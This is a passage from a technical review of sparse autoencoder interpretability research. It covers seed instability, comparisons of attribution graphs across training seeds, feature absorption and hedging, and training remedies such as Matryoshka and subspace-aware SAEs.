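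Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. When dictionaries for two neighbouring layers contain similar latents, some of that similarity may come from the shared seed.

### How much instability matters

Seed instability may matter little for some purposes because few of the latents active on a typical token are unstable. In the main GPT-2 setting, the firing rates imply that only two or three of the 64 active latents are unstable, while 32 to 38 are stable. An analyst who wants a rough description of what a layer represents will get much the same one from any run.

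The remaining 24 to 29 active latents recur in only some runs. They fire about as often as the average latent, and the removal experiments didn't test them. Any of them could be a node in one seed's circuit for a prompt and have no counterpart in another seed's circuit. Match rates can't show how often this changes the explanation, because they count every latent equally, whether or not it affects the answer. Measuring that requires comparing graphs built from two seeds.

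Unstable latents often respond to word fragments, so a spelling circuit, such as those for words beginning with "E", may depend on them more than processing average text does, while a grammar circuit may depend on them less.

Instability matters more when an analyst draws a conclusion from a missing node. In the Pythia dictionaries, about a third of latents appeared in only one of nine runs, and some of these had clear meanings. Failing to find a latent for deception in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has no concept of deception, even before considering absorption. Searching several dictionaries would strengthen the evidence, although the share of latents unique to one run fell only slowly as Paulo and Belrose added more runs.

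Comparing seeds may fail to detect absorption. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the starting weights, so a latent that merges "short" with "starts with S" could appear in every run and count as perfectly stable. On GPT-2, the SAEs with the fewest unstable latents used the original sparsity penalty, under which Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption reduces the loss.

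## Attribution graphs compared between training seeds

A researcher who counts matching latents treats a latent with no counterpart as missing, even if several latents in the other dictionary add up to it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) compared the graphs themselves.

Li trained TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. Each of eight runs produced one dictionary per layer, with 16,384 latents, of which TopK selects 32 at each token. Six runs used different starting weights and different data orders. The other two shared starting weights and differed only in data order.

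### A graph as a product of three matrices

Li writes the graph between the two layers at one token as

$$W = EJD.$$

The columns of $D$ are the decoder directions at layer 3, and the rows of $E$ are the encoder directions at layer 4. $J$ is the Jacobian of the part of the model between them, with the other token positions held fixed. One unit of a layer-3 latent adds its decoder direction to the activation, $J$ converts this into a change at layer 4, and $E$ converts that into changes in the encoder scores. Each entry of $W$ is therefore an edge weight before it is multiplied by the source latent's coefficient.

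$J$ belongs to the model, so it is the same for every seed. Suppose each decoder direction in dictionary A is a weighted sum of decoder directions in dictionary B, and each encoder row in A is a weighted sum of encoder rows in B. If the matrix $N$ contains the recipes for the encoder rows and $M$ those for the decoder directions, then $E_A = N E_B$ and $D_A = D_B M$. Substituting both into the formula for A's graph puts $N$ in front of B's graph and $M$ behind it:

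$$W_A = N\,(E_B J D_B)\,M = N W_B M.$$

For example, let A have a latent with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), and let B have two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have the same later latent, with encoder row (0.3, 0.4), and $J$ leaves activations unchanged. The edge weight into the later latent is 0.5 from A's latent, and 0.3 and 0.4 from B's. The recipe for A's latent is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), and applying it to B's edges gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. One-to-one matching would pair A's latent with (0, 1), the closer of the two, and give only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

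A weighted sum of B's latents can almost always reproduce A's vector if weights can be positive or negative and the number of latents is unlimited, because 16,384 directions easily span 512 dimensions. The comparison is informative only if the sums use few latents. Li allowed only positive weights and at most 32 latents per sum. A search added B's latents one at a time until their weighted sum reached a cosine similarity of 0.9 with A's vector or contained 32 latents.

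### Recombining latents instead of matching them

Li scored each reconstructed graph $\widehat W$ by the share of the original's squared weights that it reproduced, adding up over tokens $t$:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert W_t - \widehat W_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert W_t\rVert^2}.$$

A perfect copy scores 1 and a graph with no edges scores 0. The measure is fairly lenient. In the example, predicting 0.32 instead of 0.5 is a 36% error, but it scores 0.87.

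The table gives averages over all 30 ordered pairs of the six seeds, and over both directions for the pair with the same starting weights, at 1,024 tokens of ordinary text.

| Part of A's graph | Latents of B available | Method | Different seeds | Same start, different data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | All | One-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph | All | Recombination | 0.57 | 0.64 |
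| A's selected latents | B's selected latents | One-to-one matching | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| A's selected latents | B's selected latents | Recombination | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| A's selected latents | All | Recombination | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Across the whole graph, recombination reproduces more than twice as much as one-to-one matching. Many latents that appear to be missing in a match count therefore reflect the same directions divided differently. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents cover similar regions in every run.

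Some of the 0.57 comes from having many latents to choose from. When Li rotated B's directions at random, which destroyed any correspondence with A's, the same search still scored 0.13. Recipes of randomly chosen latents scored 0.003, but they are an easier baseline to beat because they involve no search.

The recipes were also longer and less accurate than Li had hoped. The search reached a cosine similarity of 0.9 for 71% of layer-3 decoder directions, with a median of five latents, but for only 24% of layer-4 encoder rows. Li had required in advance a median of at most four latents and a success rate of at least half for both. The whole-graph score kept rising up to the longest recipes allowed, from 0.25 with one latent to 0.46 with eight and 0.57 with 32. With 32 latents, a single edge in A can depend on 32 × 32 = 1,024 edges in B, so a computer can use the translation but an analyst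 could hardly read it.

Starting from the same weights makes two dictionaries only somewhat more similar. At layer 3, 30% of latents in the pair with shared starting weights had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 20% for different seeds. The share in the first pair had fallen to 30% during training, so a different data order was enough to make the two dictionaries diverge.

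### What the cutoff removes

The whole graph has about 268 million entries per token, most of them between latents that are off. An analyst normally sees only the entries between selected latents, here 32 × 32. On this part of A's graph, recombination scores 0.85 when it can use every latent in B, but 0.47 when it can use only the latents selected in B at that token.

The score of 0.85 is higher than the whole-graph score of 0.57, probably because latents that fire often, which tend to be stable between seeds, are easier to rebuild. But the two scores measure different parts of the graph, so only the drop from 0.85 to 0.47 isolates the effect of B's selection.

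Under TopK, the cutoff is the $k$-th highest encoder score. Suppose the activation in the example is (1.8, 2.4) and $k$ is 1. A keeps its one latent, with a coefficient of 3. B's latents score 1.8 and 2.4, so B keeps only (0, 1), and recombination gives an edge weight of 0.32 instead of 0.5. The result would be the same if the rejected latent had scored 2.39. Li proves that the part of the graph lost this way depends on which latents fall below the cutoff, not on how far below.

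Most of the loss still involves latents near the cutoff. When Li restored the 10% of B's unselected latents with scores closest to the cutoff, the graph recovered 73% of the drop, which brought its score to about 0.75. Restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. This makes sense because latents in B that resemble A's selected latents respond to much the same activations, so they tend to score highly even when they don't reach the top 32. At layer 4, when a selected latent had a partner in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, the other dictionary selected that partner at the same token only 84% of the time.

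A tenth is still about 1,635 latents at each layer, roughly 50 times as many as TopK selects. Li recommends restoring latents near the cutoff when comparing two seeds. Restoring them is practical for a calculation, but a graph with that many nodes would be impossible to read.

### Changes of description and losses

Recombination captures 0.85 of the graph on A's selected latents, so the dictionaries differ mostly in description. But 0.38 of the graph depends on latents that B contains but that were not selected for its graph, and an analyst who looks only at B's graph would miss that part. The remaining 0.15 could be concepts that B never learned, like the latent for Supreme Court citations that Paulo and Belrose found in only one run, or content that longer recipes would capture.

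The 0.38 may overstate the loss because each recipe is the same for every token. Suppose A has separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", while B has merged the two on the word "short". The recipe for A's S latent consists only of B's S latent, which is off on this word. Li's method therefore counts the edge from "starts with S" to "say S" as lost, although B's "short" latent supplies the same input.

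In other cases, the missing contribution goes into the error node. With the activation (1.8, 2.4), B's selected latent contributes 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96 to the later latent. The error node contains the remaining (1.8, 0) and contributes 1.8 × 0.3 = 0.54. Together they contribute 1.5, the same as A's single latent (3 × 0.5). An analyst would know that something was missing but couldn't tell what it was. Li's score doesn't distinguish this case from the one in which another latent takes over the effect.

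Recombination also helps less when only selected latents are available, raising the score from 0.36 to 0.47, compared with 0.22 to 0.57 on the whole graph. Li's *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* reports a similar result for image models. Removing a latent and removing its match in another seed's dictionary had nearly the same effect on the output for 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs in three settings. Replacing the match with a weighted combination of the other dictionary's latents raised these figures only to 13%, 43% and 72%. An inactive latent contributes nothing to such a combination, whatever its direction.

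Even a perfect score would not show that either dictionary matches the model. Both graphs are views of the same $J$, so if two seeds absorbed the S of "short" in the same way, their graphs would translate into each other exactly and contain the same error.

The seed comparison comes from a single author, Li, who tested one small model and one pair of adjacent layers. Li trained the dictionaries on about 200 million activations, and the share of latents that closely matched between seeds was still rising when training ended, so longer training might improve the scores. The tokens came from ordinary text rather than prompts with a known circuit, and the score weights each edge by its squared size, not by its effect on the answer. A score of 0.47 therefore doesn't measure how often an analyst would reach different explanations of a behaviour from two seeds.

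### A dictionary in the middle of the path

Most circuits span more than two layers. Li tested whether graphs for neighbouring layers can be joined, using public TopK dictionaries for layers 3, 4 and 5 of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 latents and 16 selected per token. Only one seed of these dictionaries is available, so this test did not compare seeds.

Li multiplied the coefficient of one layer-3 latent by 0, 0.5 or 0.9 and predicted how the coefficients at layer 5 would change. To carry the prediction through layer 4, one can either compute the change in that layer's coefficients and decode it into a change in the activation, or carry the activation change directly without using the layer-4 dictionary. The errors are medians relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change would give an error of 1.

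| What the calculation carries through layer 4 | Error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Predicted coefficients, with the original selection | 0.884 |
| Predicted coefficients, with latents selected again | 0.999 |
| Exact coefficients | 0.996 |
| Predicted activation change | 0.053 |
| Exact activation change | 0.029 |

Li's own method for predicting interventions selects the top $k$ latents again from their predicted scores. It predicts the next layer's coefficients much more accurately than the standard graph does, but it did not help here. Even the exact coefficients failed, so the calculation goes wrong because it leaves out the change in the reconstruction error, not because the layer-4 latents are poorly predicted.

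For example, take latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1), with $k = 1$, and an activation of (1, 0.95). The reconstruction is (1, 0). If an intervention changes the activation to (0.9, 0.95), the other latent becomes active instead, and the reconstruction becomes (0, 0.95). The activation changes by (−0.1, 0), but the reconstruction changes by (−1, 0.95), which is nearly 14 times as large. The reconstruction error changes by (0.9, −0.95), which cancels the excess. An error node has no incoming edges, so a calculation that follows only the latents treats the error as fixed and leaves out this cancellation.

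Such switches are common in real dictionaries. Across the five pairs of public TopK dictionaries that Li tested, removing one latent changed which latents were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When this happened, the reconstruction typically changed 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as the activation did, and in a rather different direction.

The same problem affects the model's output. On subject–verb agreement prompts, Li inserted the exact layer-4 coefficients from after an intervention but kept the reconstruction error from before it. The resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb was off by 0.269 on average, which is worse than assuming that the intervention had no effect, which would have been off by 0.237.

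These results apply most directly to graphs that pass through an SAE of the residual stream at every layer. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an edge can run from a latent to a much later layer along the residual stream, so the graph depends less on the dictionaries in between. Errors still accumulated over layers in their replacement model, however. Li did not test transcoders.

Staying in the model's own activations would also let researchers compare seeds across two steps. The identity $W_A = N W_B M$ holds for any $J$, including the combined Jacobian from layer 3 to layer 5, so the comparison would not need a layer-4 dictionary. It would cover the total effect of each layer-3 latent on each layer-5 latent, but without nodes at layer 4, it could not show whether the two seeds agree on the step in between.

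## What later steps can recover from a faulty dictionary

Li could rebuild much of one seed's graph from another seed's latents, so a later step can undo some of the differences between dictionaries. This suggests that later analysis can sometimes repair the damage when a dictionary divides an activation badly. Whether it can depends on what information the later step has.

### Two models that produce the same graphs

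The view is correct about any step that receives only the active latents, their coefficients and labels, and the edges between them. Two invented models show why. Model A spells by a general rule. It represents "short" as $s + c$, and its later "say S" latent reads only $s$. Its dictionary has merged the two directions, so the graph for "short" has a "short" node with a coefficient of $\sqrt2$ and an edge of 1 to "say S".

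Model B has memorised how "short" begins. It represents the word as $\sqrt2\,c$, with no S component, and its "say S" latent has encoder row $s + c/\sqrt2$. Its dictionary is faultless and has a latent for $c$, which fires at $\sqrt2$ on "short". The edge to "say S" is

$$\sqrt2\,\langle c,\ s + c/\sqrt2\rangle = 1.$$

For all other S words, both models' graphs have a "starts with S" node with a coefficient of 1 and an edge of 1.

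The two models' graphs are therefore identical on every prompt, and an analyst would give their latents the same labels because they fire on the same words. Even with more prompts or better clustering, any procedure that takes only graphs as input must give the same answer for both models, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

Analysts usually have more than the graph, though. They can check the dictionary's weights, where the decoder direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $s$ in model A and 0 in model B. They can also remove $s$ from the activation, which stops only model A from outputting "S" on this word.

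### Where the missing concept went

Some concepts are missing from the reconstruction altogether. The SAEs for the GPT-2 name mover had latents for very few S names, although ablating those names changed the model's answer. Combining latents cannot recover a direction that none of them contains. But the model's activation still contains it, so an analyst can train a probe on the activation, examine the vector behind the error node, or add latents from a wider dictionary, as in stitching.

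Absorption leaves nothing in the error node, because the reconstruction still includes the information that "short" starts with S. A latent with a different label carries that information, so a repair has to move it to the latent for words that start with S.

A concept without its own latent can also be represented by a combination of latents. The dictionary with nine latents for coloured shapes has none for "blue", but the sum of the three latents for blue shapes recovers it. In such cases, the active latents can be enough to identify the concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examines 120 pairs of Gemma-2-2B latents that fire together far more often than chance. For 31% of the pairs, a short rule described the tokens on which both latents fired. For example, one latent responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs for arranging and sorting,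 and both fired on verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete". Rules for the tokens on which only one latent fired almost never worked (1% to 4%).

Finally, a gap may need no repair because the model barely represents the concept. The same study looked at Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" and "meN-" that a probe classified correctly but the general letter latents missed. Another latent had absorbed the letter in only 1 of 84 "ber-" cases and 6 of 243 "meN-" cases. The researchers explain this by saying that the model encodes the first letter of these words weakly. Filling every gap in a letter latent would therefore add nodes for information that the model may hardly use.

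### Taking the S out of "short"

For absorption, the repair is a projection. The merged latent contributes its coefficient times its decoder direction, and the part of this along $s$ is

$$\left\langle \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{s+c}{\sqrt2},\ s\right\rangle = \langle s + c,\ s\rangle = 1,$$

which is exactly the amount that the "starts with S" latent would have supplied. An analyst can then replace the "short" node with two nodes, one for $s$ and one for the remainder $c$. Their edges to "say S" are 1 and 0, so the corrected graph gives the right explanation. The projection is also 1 if the activation is $s + 8c$.

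Chanin and colleagues applied this projection to latent 1085, and the absorption score of Karvonen and colleagues also uses it. Both require the decoder and a probe direction for $s$.

The projection is exact only if $s$ and $c$ are orthogonal. If their cosine similarity is 0.1, projecting $s + 8c$ onto $s$ gives 1.8 instead of 1, because the part specific to "short" also points slightly along $s$. This overcounting may occur in practice. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes latent 2108, from a dictionary of about 4,000 latents, which absorbs the S of 306 tokens. On eight of these tokens, it supplies between 1.14 and 2.05 times as much of the S direction as the whole activation contains, so other terms must cancel the excess or the reconstruction is wrong.

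Latent 2108 also shows that a merged latent doesn't always represent a narrower concept. It responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, and only 56% of the tokens on which it fires begin with S. It adds its S component on "estanding", so projecting this latent alone would put a "starts with S" node in the graph for a word that begins with E. Projecting the whole activation avoids this problem but no longer uses the dictionary to find the concept.

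Manual repair is laborious because many latents are involved. In a dictionary with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, an average of 79 latents absorbed each letter, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

### Concepts nobody has thought to probe

Without $s$, an analyst can still split the merged latent, but in infinitely many ways. For example, projecting $s + c$ onto $0.8s + 0.6c$ gives 1.4, even though the model may never use that direction. The projection measures how much of a chosen direction is present, but it doesn't help the analyst choose the direction.

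Labels can replace the probe in measuring absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* measured the share of a letter's tokens on which a narrower latent fired and the general one did not. Across TopK dictionaries, this share had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based absorption rate, and 0.993 when the general latents were also chosen without a probe. Both versions still required knowing which tokens began with each letter. For nouns, the labels can come from an existing list of categories, such as WordNet, a database of word meanings from which Zhang and colleagues drew some of their noun families.

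An analyst without labels could take $s$ from the general latent. In the toy experiments of Chanin and colleagues, absorption changed when the parent latent fired but left its decoder direction correct. The analyst could therefore project the active latents onto the decoder directions of the silent ones and look for large values. Each candidate would still need an ablation test, because related concepts share directions for many reasons. The cosine similarity of 0.12 between latent 1085 and the S probe, for example, is about six times the typical overlap of random directions in this model, but latents don't point in random directions. The method fails when the dictionary has no general latent, as with "blue".

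The encoder scores of silent latents are another clue. In TopK dictionaries, a general latent that loses its place to a narrower one often still has a positive score. With $k = 20$, this was true on 85% to 96% of such tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. However, with $k$ at 80 or more, the general latent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so an analyst would have to go through hundreds or thousands of silent latents at one token to reach it.

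Chanin and colleagues proposed a mismatch between a latent's encoder row and decoder direction as a sign of absorption, but this is unlikely to reveal a single absorbed word. If the activation for "short" is $s + 8c$, a general latent without a bias can stay off with the encoder row $s - c/8$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.992 with its decoder direction $s$. It would take 36 such words to lower the similarity to 0.8. Liu and Deng report that the average for all latents is roughly 0.8 in dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B and about 0.55 in early layers. They also report that the average for Llama-3.1-8B is well below Gemma's. Ordinary latents are therefore at least as mismatched as one that has lost 36 words.

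Chanin and colleagues were more hopeful about extending meta-SAEs, which break decoder directions into parts without needing labels. Leask and colleagues found first-letter components in "Einstein" and "Rugby", the kind of parts this method would need to recover. But a meta-SAE also has a sparsity penalty or limit, so it could merge the same concepts again.

### Agreement between pruning settings

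Some later steps keep the dictionary fixed and try to make the circuit more reliable. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, addresses the analyst's choice of how much of an attribution graph to prune. The method prunes one graph under $B$ settings and gives each edge a stability score,

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings that keep edge } e}{B}.$$

Edges that survive every setting form the core. Those that survive at least half of the settings, but not all, are "contingent", and the rest count as noise. The settings must not be nested, because the edges common to a nested series are just the edges that survive the strictest setting. Parekh therefore uses some settings with a strict threshold for nodes and a loose one for edges, and others with the reverse.

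With nine settings, the core retained 81% of the total edge weight on 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 89% on 20 prompts for Llama-3.2-1B. The cores were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs. In a causal test on 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the core nodes' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards the other answer by 19.4 on average, while replacing an equal number of other nodes with similar influence moved it by 1.6. The core nodes therefore matter to the output, at least on short factual prompts.

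But every setting prunes the same graph. In the example, the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", so no setting can restore its edge to "say S". The edge from the merged "short" latent has all the weight and would survive every setting, so the method would give its highest score to the edge with the misleading label.

Splitting could make the scores worse. If ten latents divide an edge of weight 1 equally, each gets an edge of 0.1, and pruning removes weak edges first. In a larger comparison, edges that survived all 25 settings had, on average, about 70 times the influence of those that survived only one. A mechanism divided among many latents could therefore be classed as noise. Varying the dictionary as well as the thresholds would test more of the analysis, but it would require a way to match edges between dictionaries.

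### Grouping latents by how they respond

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) automates the grouping that Ameisen and colleagues did by hand. A language model writes four or five related prompts, called probes, about the main concepts in a graph. The method records where each latent in the graph fires most strongly on these prompts, and fixed rules then assign the latent a role and a name. A latent that always peaks on "Texas" is named "Texas", and one that peaks on words such as "is" or "the" just before "capital" is named "Say (capital)". Latents with the same role and name form a supernode.

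For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method placed 458 of 1,182 latents in eight supernodes. A human analyst's version has 21 latents in five. To test the groups, the researchers suppressed those for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model named the new capital. With Texas as the new state, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the other 49 states and the human ones for 38. They repeated the test on other kinds of facts:

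| Fact | Pairs | Success with automatic groups | Success with random latents | Success with the most influential latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These rates count the best of several combinations of groups for each pair, after a search over intervention strengths, so an intervention fixed in advance would do worse. The random latents also had several attempts and a search over strengths, so the gap between them and the groups is good evidence that the groups represent the concepts they are named after.

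The method can repair a split feature if its pieces are in the graph and respond to the same word or promote the same word. The three "Digital" latents in the acronym graph are a good candidate. The method could also help with the "say 'during'" latents, because fixed rules, rather than an analyst's judgement, could give supernodes the same name in graphs that share no latents. However, two different mechanisms for producing the same word could also share a name.

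The order variable in GPT-2 is much harder to recover. Its ten or more pieces fired on sets of prompts with no clear meaning, and a latent can't peak on "which name came first" because it isn't a word. The rules also leave latents with inconsistent responses ungrouped, and one would expect these pieces to respond inconsistently.

Probe prompts can't reveal absorption because they test when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, while the absorbed "starts with S" feature is in the decoder direction. Latent 1085 would peak on "short" in every prompt containing that word and not fire on other S words, so the naming rules would label it "short".

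### Comparing with a second dictionary

Comparing a dictionary with a second one can reveal absorption without a probe. Suvorikova and colleagues make this comparison with optimal transport, a method for moving material from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Here the material is each latent's share of the dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared coefficient. The penalty for moving energy between two latents is small if they fire together and up to 2 if they never do. A latent's energy can go to several latents in the other dictionary, so the method can represent a split that one-to-one matching would miss.

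For absorption, suppose a text contains ten S words, two of which are "short". Dictionary A has separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", which fire at 1 wherever they apply, so their energies are 10 and 2 (before dividing by the total). Dictionary B has merged them. Its S latent fires on eight words, for an energy of 8, and its merged latent fires at $\sqrt2$ on two, for an energy of 4. The cheapest plan is:

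| From dictionary A | To B's "starts with S" | To B's merged "short" |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" (10) | 8 | 2 |
| "short" (2) | 0 | 2 |

A fifth of the S latent's energy goes to the merged latent, exactly the share that B has absorbed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the two concepts' strengths are proportional where they overlap. The analyst doesn't need labels or knowledge of $s$.

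The proof considers only these four latents, while in a full dictionary thousands of others compete for the same energy. It also assumes that similarity is measured by when latents fire. The paper constructs a case in which the plan no longer gives the absorbed share when the cost is based on the latents' effects on the output instead.

More importantly, dictionary A must have kept the general latent active on "short". If both dictionaries absorbed it in the same way, as two seeds may, their latents would match perfectly and the plan would not reveal the absorption. A denser dictionary is more promising than a second seed. In the TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, raising L0 from 40 to 160 reduced the share of a letter's tokens with only a narrower latent active from 35% to 4%. But the general latent's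 precision also fell from 0.80 to 0.42, so the plan would compare the sparse dictionary with a rather poor letter detector.

The experiments of Suvorikova and colleagues compare seeds and topics and show why partial matches are useful, but they do not test the absorption result on trained dictionaries. Two small dictionaries for a model trained on children's stories each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". Of the first latent's energy, 98.75% went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's total. A match count would record one match or none. In six larger comparisons, covering three models at two widths, the latents with the lowest energy held about 10% of the total energy but accounted for 28% to 40% of the transport cost. Much of the disagreement between seeds is therefore among latents that fire rarely or weakly, and a score weighted by energy alone would largely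 hide it.

Transport also can't show which dictionary is right. Even if the model had memorised "short", as model B did, a transport plan could still show that one dictionary had merged what another kept apart. Suvorikova and colleagues point out that the fractions do not establish that two latents mean the same thing or affect the output equally. Establishing this requires an intervention on the model.

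### What remains of the claim

Some later steps can repair a faulty dictionary because they draw on information outside the graph, such as the decoder, the model's activations, labelled examples or another dictionary. Steps that work only from the graph, including consensus over pruning settings, cannot. To recover a distinction that the graph lacks, an analyst needs a source for it outside the graph and an intervention to check that the model uses it.

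This requirement is easy to meet for spelling, where anyone can label the words. For a concept such as deception, an analyst can collect labelled examples and test for it directly, though the examples may not cover the form it takes in the model. For a concept nobody has named, a second dictionary or the scores of silent latents may suggest candidates, but these methods can't show that the list is complete.

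## Training methods that aim to prevent absorption and seed dependence

Researchers have proposed several changes to training that aim to prevent distortions in the dictionary rather than repair them afterwards. Most target either absorption or seed dependence.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed the best-known remedy for absorption. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first $m_1$ latents, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss adds up the errors:

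$$\mathcal L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h - \hat h_{m_i} \rVert^2 .$$

The main dictionaries, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, had nested levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so training favours general concepts in them. Latents after the first 30,720 contribute only to the fifth reconstruction and can be more specific.

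The activation $s + c$ for "short" illustrates why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner level contains only the "starts with S" latent and the outer level adds one more. If the second latent represents $c$ alone, the inner level reconstructs "short" as $s$, with a squared error of 1. If the second latent merges $s$ and $c$ and the S latent stays off, the inner level reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs "short" exactly in both cases. If the sparsity penalty applies only to the full dictionary, merging reduces the penalty by $0.59\lambda$ but adds 1 to the inner error, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above 1.7. A penalty that large would shrink a coefficient of 1 to about 0.15.

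The Gemma dictionaries used BatchTopK instead of a penalty. BatchTopK keeps the highest encoder scores across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. At an L0 of 40, the absorption score was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for the ordinary SAE. It explained slightly less of the activations' variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

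The protection depends on where the levels begin and end. If a parent and its child both join at the same level, every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other, so merging them carries no extra penalty. More than half of the latents in the Gemma dictionary (34,816 of 65,536) join at the last level. First letters are very common concepts, so their latents probably join at an early level, and a score based on first letters may overstate the protection for rarer parents.

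Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on most of their tests at an L0 between 40 and 200, but often lost that lead above 200. Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing an unwanted concept from a classifier in Gemma-2-2B, but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

### Narrow dictionaries mix correlated concepts

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries, which have a different distortion. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with fewer latents than there are concepts mixes correlated concepts together, an effect the paper calls hedging.

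In their smallest hierarchical example, an SAE has a single latent for two concepts, a parent and a child, with orthogonal directions. The parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always with the parent. Ideally, the latent would represent only the parent, but the trained latent also included the child's direction, about a quarter as strongly as the parent's.

The reconstruction error accounts for this figure. Let the latent point along $s + rc$, where $r$ is the amount of the child's direction mixed in. With the best coefficient for each input and no sparsity penalty, the average squared error is

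$$\frac{0.20\,r^2 + 0.05\,(1-r)^2}{1+r^2}.$$

A pure parent latent ($r = 0$) has an error of 0.050. The error reaches its minimum of 0.038 at $r \approx 0.24$, where the latent has a small error on the 20% of inputs with the parent alone but a lower error than before on the 5% with both.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent the parent's latent from including the child's direction. The child never occurs without the parent, so including its direction doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the two concepts were only correlated, a strong enough penalty did remove the mixture. When they tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second concept's direction, whatever the penalty.

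To measure hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, this training should remove part of the new latents' directions from them, so the team measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The shift was by far the largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536, the widest tested. In one case, the team added a single latent, which learned to detect style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets and other files.

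Hedging would add false edges to a circuit. On an S word other than "short", the activation is just $s$, but the hedged latent contributes about $0.95s + 0.22c$. A later latent that reads only $c$ appears to receive 0.22 from "starts with S". The error node contributes −0.22, which cancels this, so an analyst who pruned the error node would be left with a connection the model doesn't have.

Narrowing a dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging, and the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE have the same effect. Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder row, whereas hedging adds it, so Chanin and colleagues balanced the two by giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. With one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level produced nearly perfect latents.

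For Gemma-2-2B, they trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents with five levels. The best overall weighting gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of 0.32. These dictionaries beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, classification from a few latents and one test of concept removal, and their absorption stayed low. On a second test of concept removal, giving the inner levels more weight worked better, but they could not explain why. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every parent and child, so both distortions remain.

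### Concepts with more than one dimension

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* traces splitting to the assumption that each concept has one direction. In Mistral-7B, the activations for the months form a ring in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes the month names the model predicts. A ring lies in a plane, so no single direction can describe it.

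Suppose activations lie on a circle, like those for months, and an SAE can use only one latent for each activation. It needs 32 evenly spaced directions to keep the error below 10% of the activation's length everywhere on the circle, and 315 to keep it below 1%, although two coordinates would describe every point exactly. The paper proves a general version of this result for concepts with any number of dimensions when too few latents can be active together.

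It also proves that the sparsity penalty favours extra directions even when enough latents can be active. For the point (1, 1), the penalty is 2 with latents along the two axes, but 1.41 with an additional latent along the diagonal. Merging "short" with "starts with S" gives the same reduction. The proof concerns a penalty on coefficients and does not extend to TopK.

A subspace-aware SAE replaces single latents with groups that each span several dimensions. A rule like TopK selects whole groups, so each selected group counts once toward the sparsity limit, however many of its coordinates are active. A separate penalty removes dimensions that a group doesn't need. In Mistral-7B, one group contained the full ring of months. The two main groups for month names accounted for 67% of the activity of all groups that responded to them, while the 12 main latents of an ordinary SAE accounted for 28%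 of the activity of all latents that responded.

In GPT-2, subspace-aware SAEs had less absorption for families of concepts than ordinary SAEs with the same budget, and a classifier could identify a family's members more accurately from a few coordinates. But the subspace-aware SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.

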